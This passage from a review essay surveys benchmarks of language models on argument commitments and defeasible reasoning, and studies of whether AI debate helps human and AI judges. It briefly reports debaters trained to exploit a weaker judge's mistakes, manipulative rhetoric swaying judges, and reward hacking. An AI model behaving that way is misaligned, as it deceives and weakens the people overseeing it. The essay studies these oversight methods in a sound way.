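| Clarity | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Plausibility | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models did well on the last three rows partly because most answers were relevant, clear and plausible, so a model could score highly by finding few faults. They did badly at judging whether a commitment helped or harmed the witness. Larger models did somewhat better at this, but versions trained to reason at length did not. One of these repeatedly reversed its verdict on Ofshe's admission before wrongly calling it beneficial, because it treated his attempt to limit the damage as the effect of the whole answer.

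The models included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more recent ones may do better. The study also provides little evidence about whether models can detect contradictions, because witnesses rarely contradicted themselves. Even the annotators averaged a hit rate of only 25% on these cases.

Zheng and colleagues measure whether a commitment helps or harms the witness, but a questioner who uses but-then needs to know what follows from the commitment. When the alibi witness admits to being a student, for example, the answer would probably count as neutral, although the prosecutor needed it for a later objection. The researchers deliberately exclude such delayed traps from the score, so a model could do well and still be unable to plan a series of but-then moves.

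### Judging exceptions

The answering party in a but-then dialogue has to recognise when an exception blocks a step. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of this kind of reasoning. Its 1,440 problems use ASPIC+, a framework with strict and defeasible rules in which arguments can attack a premise, rebut a conclusion or undercut a rule. A program works out which arguments survive, usually under grounded semantics, and checks the model's answer.

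The problems cover 12 tasks. In one, the model has to explain why a claim fails. In another, it has to predict which claims change status after an update. For example, P's claim would change status if O learned that Germany had balanced its budget. In others, the model has to build a counterargument or defend a claim under attack.

| Model | Problems solved completely |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3% |
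| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% |

These are each model's best results across its reasoning settings. The models often got part of an answer right without completing the task. They also did worse as the arguments became longer and more entangled. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 57.5% of the problems in the first five of the 15 levels, but only 35.0% in the last five.

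The method of comparing arguments also affected the results. The last-link rule compares only their last defeasible steps, while the weakest-link rule compares the weakest part of each whole argument. Qwen3.8 solved 51.1% of the problems with the last-link rule and 27.2% with the weakest-link rule. Caminada's system for S-arguments also uses the weakest-link rule, so models might find it hard to decide whether an S-argument succeeds.

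The overall scores combine all 12 tasks and all three kinds of attack, so they do not show separately how well models handle undercutters. Training can improve performance, though. Deveci and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for correct answers during training, and its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%.

This training may help less in an ordinary debate, because its problems either state all the relevant rules and facts at the start or let the model add new ones in a formal language. In the tax relief dialogue, P had to think of the exception about France and Germany without such help.

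Other tests include the exception in the rule itself, as Caminada did when he exempted small villages from the rule about police observation. *LOGicalThought* (2025) has a language model rewrite statements in the form "this holds unless that does". The correct label is "entailment" (the statement follows) if the evidence shows that the exception is false, and "contradiction" if the exception is true.

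The second label seems too strong for many defeasible rules. Even if Jack lives in a small village, the police may have another reason to watch him. A model that answered "we cannot tell" would be marked wrong even though it had applied the exception correctly.

People and models may also resist an exception because they have already accepted the conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) generates problems that test defeasible reasoning together with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In a but-then dialogue, this bias could lead O to keep insisting that P is committed to the fine even after P has given a good exception.

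### Whether debate helps judges

A debate also needs a judge who can tell which side is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people and several language models as judges. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of at most 100 words.

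About half of the judges started, by design, with a mistaken general belief about the topic. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, also played by Claude Opus 4.5, who argued for an assigned answer. The p-value in the table is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the procedure had no effect.

| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
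|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, debate followed by a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| People, consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

The first row is encouraging, but less so than the size of the improvement suggests. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing at random would make them right about half the time. People in this group began well below 50%, so they would have improved even by ignoring the debate and guessing. The people who questioned a consultant began at about 51% and could not have gained in this way. It seems fairer to compare the final scores, 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with a consultant, which still favour debate but by a smaller margin.

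The fourth row does not support the further claim by Carro and colleagues that the benefit carries over to related questions, because a p-value of 1.0 gives no reason to think the change was more than chance.

The researchers had not given the two AI judges in the table a mistaken belief, and both were already right about 85% of the time. Debate improved one and may have made the other worse. Larger panels did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges under any of the group procedures. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. The reverse was true in more diverse panels.

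An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), is more favourable to debate. It used claims about COVID-19 and judges with existing opinions. Debate produced more accurate judgements than consultancy for every type of judge. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Language models playing people with particular backgrounds and opinions were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports that debate helps AI judges, in this case to reward models stronger than themselves.

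These findings may differ because debaters do not always know more than the judge. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debate did better than consultancy. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat simply asking the judge. They also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This seems plausible, since a judge can learn little from debaters who know no more than the judge.

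According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour. This may also help honest debaters, if strong models usually favour the truth. But the study used a language model as judge and questions without agreed answers, so it could not measure whether the judge became more accurate. A model that sincerely favoured a false answer would presumably also argue more persuasively for it.

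Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric can sway human judges towards the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right.

Training debaters to win could make such problems worse. Carro and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. However, Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning rewards without doing what the developers intended) than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

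### Whether anyone has tested the commitment record

We cannot tell from these results whether a public commitment record helps. To find out, researchers would have to compare debates with such a record to otherwise identical debates without one. A brief search of the literature found no experiment of this kind, and none that tested a but-then move against a comparison group.

PERSUASIO comes closest to a commitment game, but it kept a record in all 192 debates, which leaves no debates without one for comparison. Its three versions of each model differ in how they write their replies, so comparing them doesn't measure the value of the record.

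Carro and colleagues instead required each debater to argue consistently with an assigned general position, so that none could use vague language to move towards its opponent's view. This rule resembles a commitment that the debater may not retract. But it applied to every debater and consultant, so the experiment cannot show whether the rule made the judges more accurate.

*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a component that collects everything the opponent has said, translates the main claims into a simple logical notation and reconstructs the reasoning that connects them. The component then looks for contradictions and unsupported assumptions that the system can use in its next reply. In the tax relief dialogue, such a program might detect that P had accepted both the deficit and the rule about fines.

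Experienced debaters preferred the system's debates in more than 75% of comparisons with other systems. The figure applies to the whole system, which also retrieves arguments from a large collection of earlier debates. It measures which debate people preferred, not whether they reached the right answer.

People have also tried out formal dialogue games. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) present a web application they built in which medical experts discuss a diagnosis using a fixed set of moves. In their example, a psychologist suggests depression, an endocrinologist suggests an underactive thyroid, and a general practitioner asks both for their reasons. The game has separate moves for asking someone to justify a statement and for asking what a term means. The second move would have been useful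 against the debater who kept changing the meaning of "taxes".

A small user study found that the game met the experts' needs for working together. But Shaheen and colleagues designed it for cooperative inquiry, so the result does not show whether a commitment record would help a judge when one side is trying to deceive.
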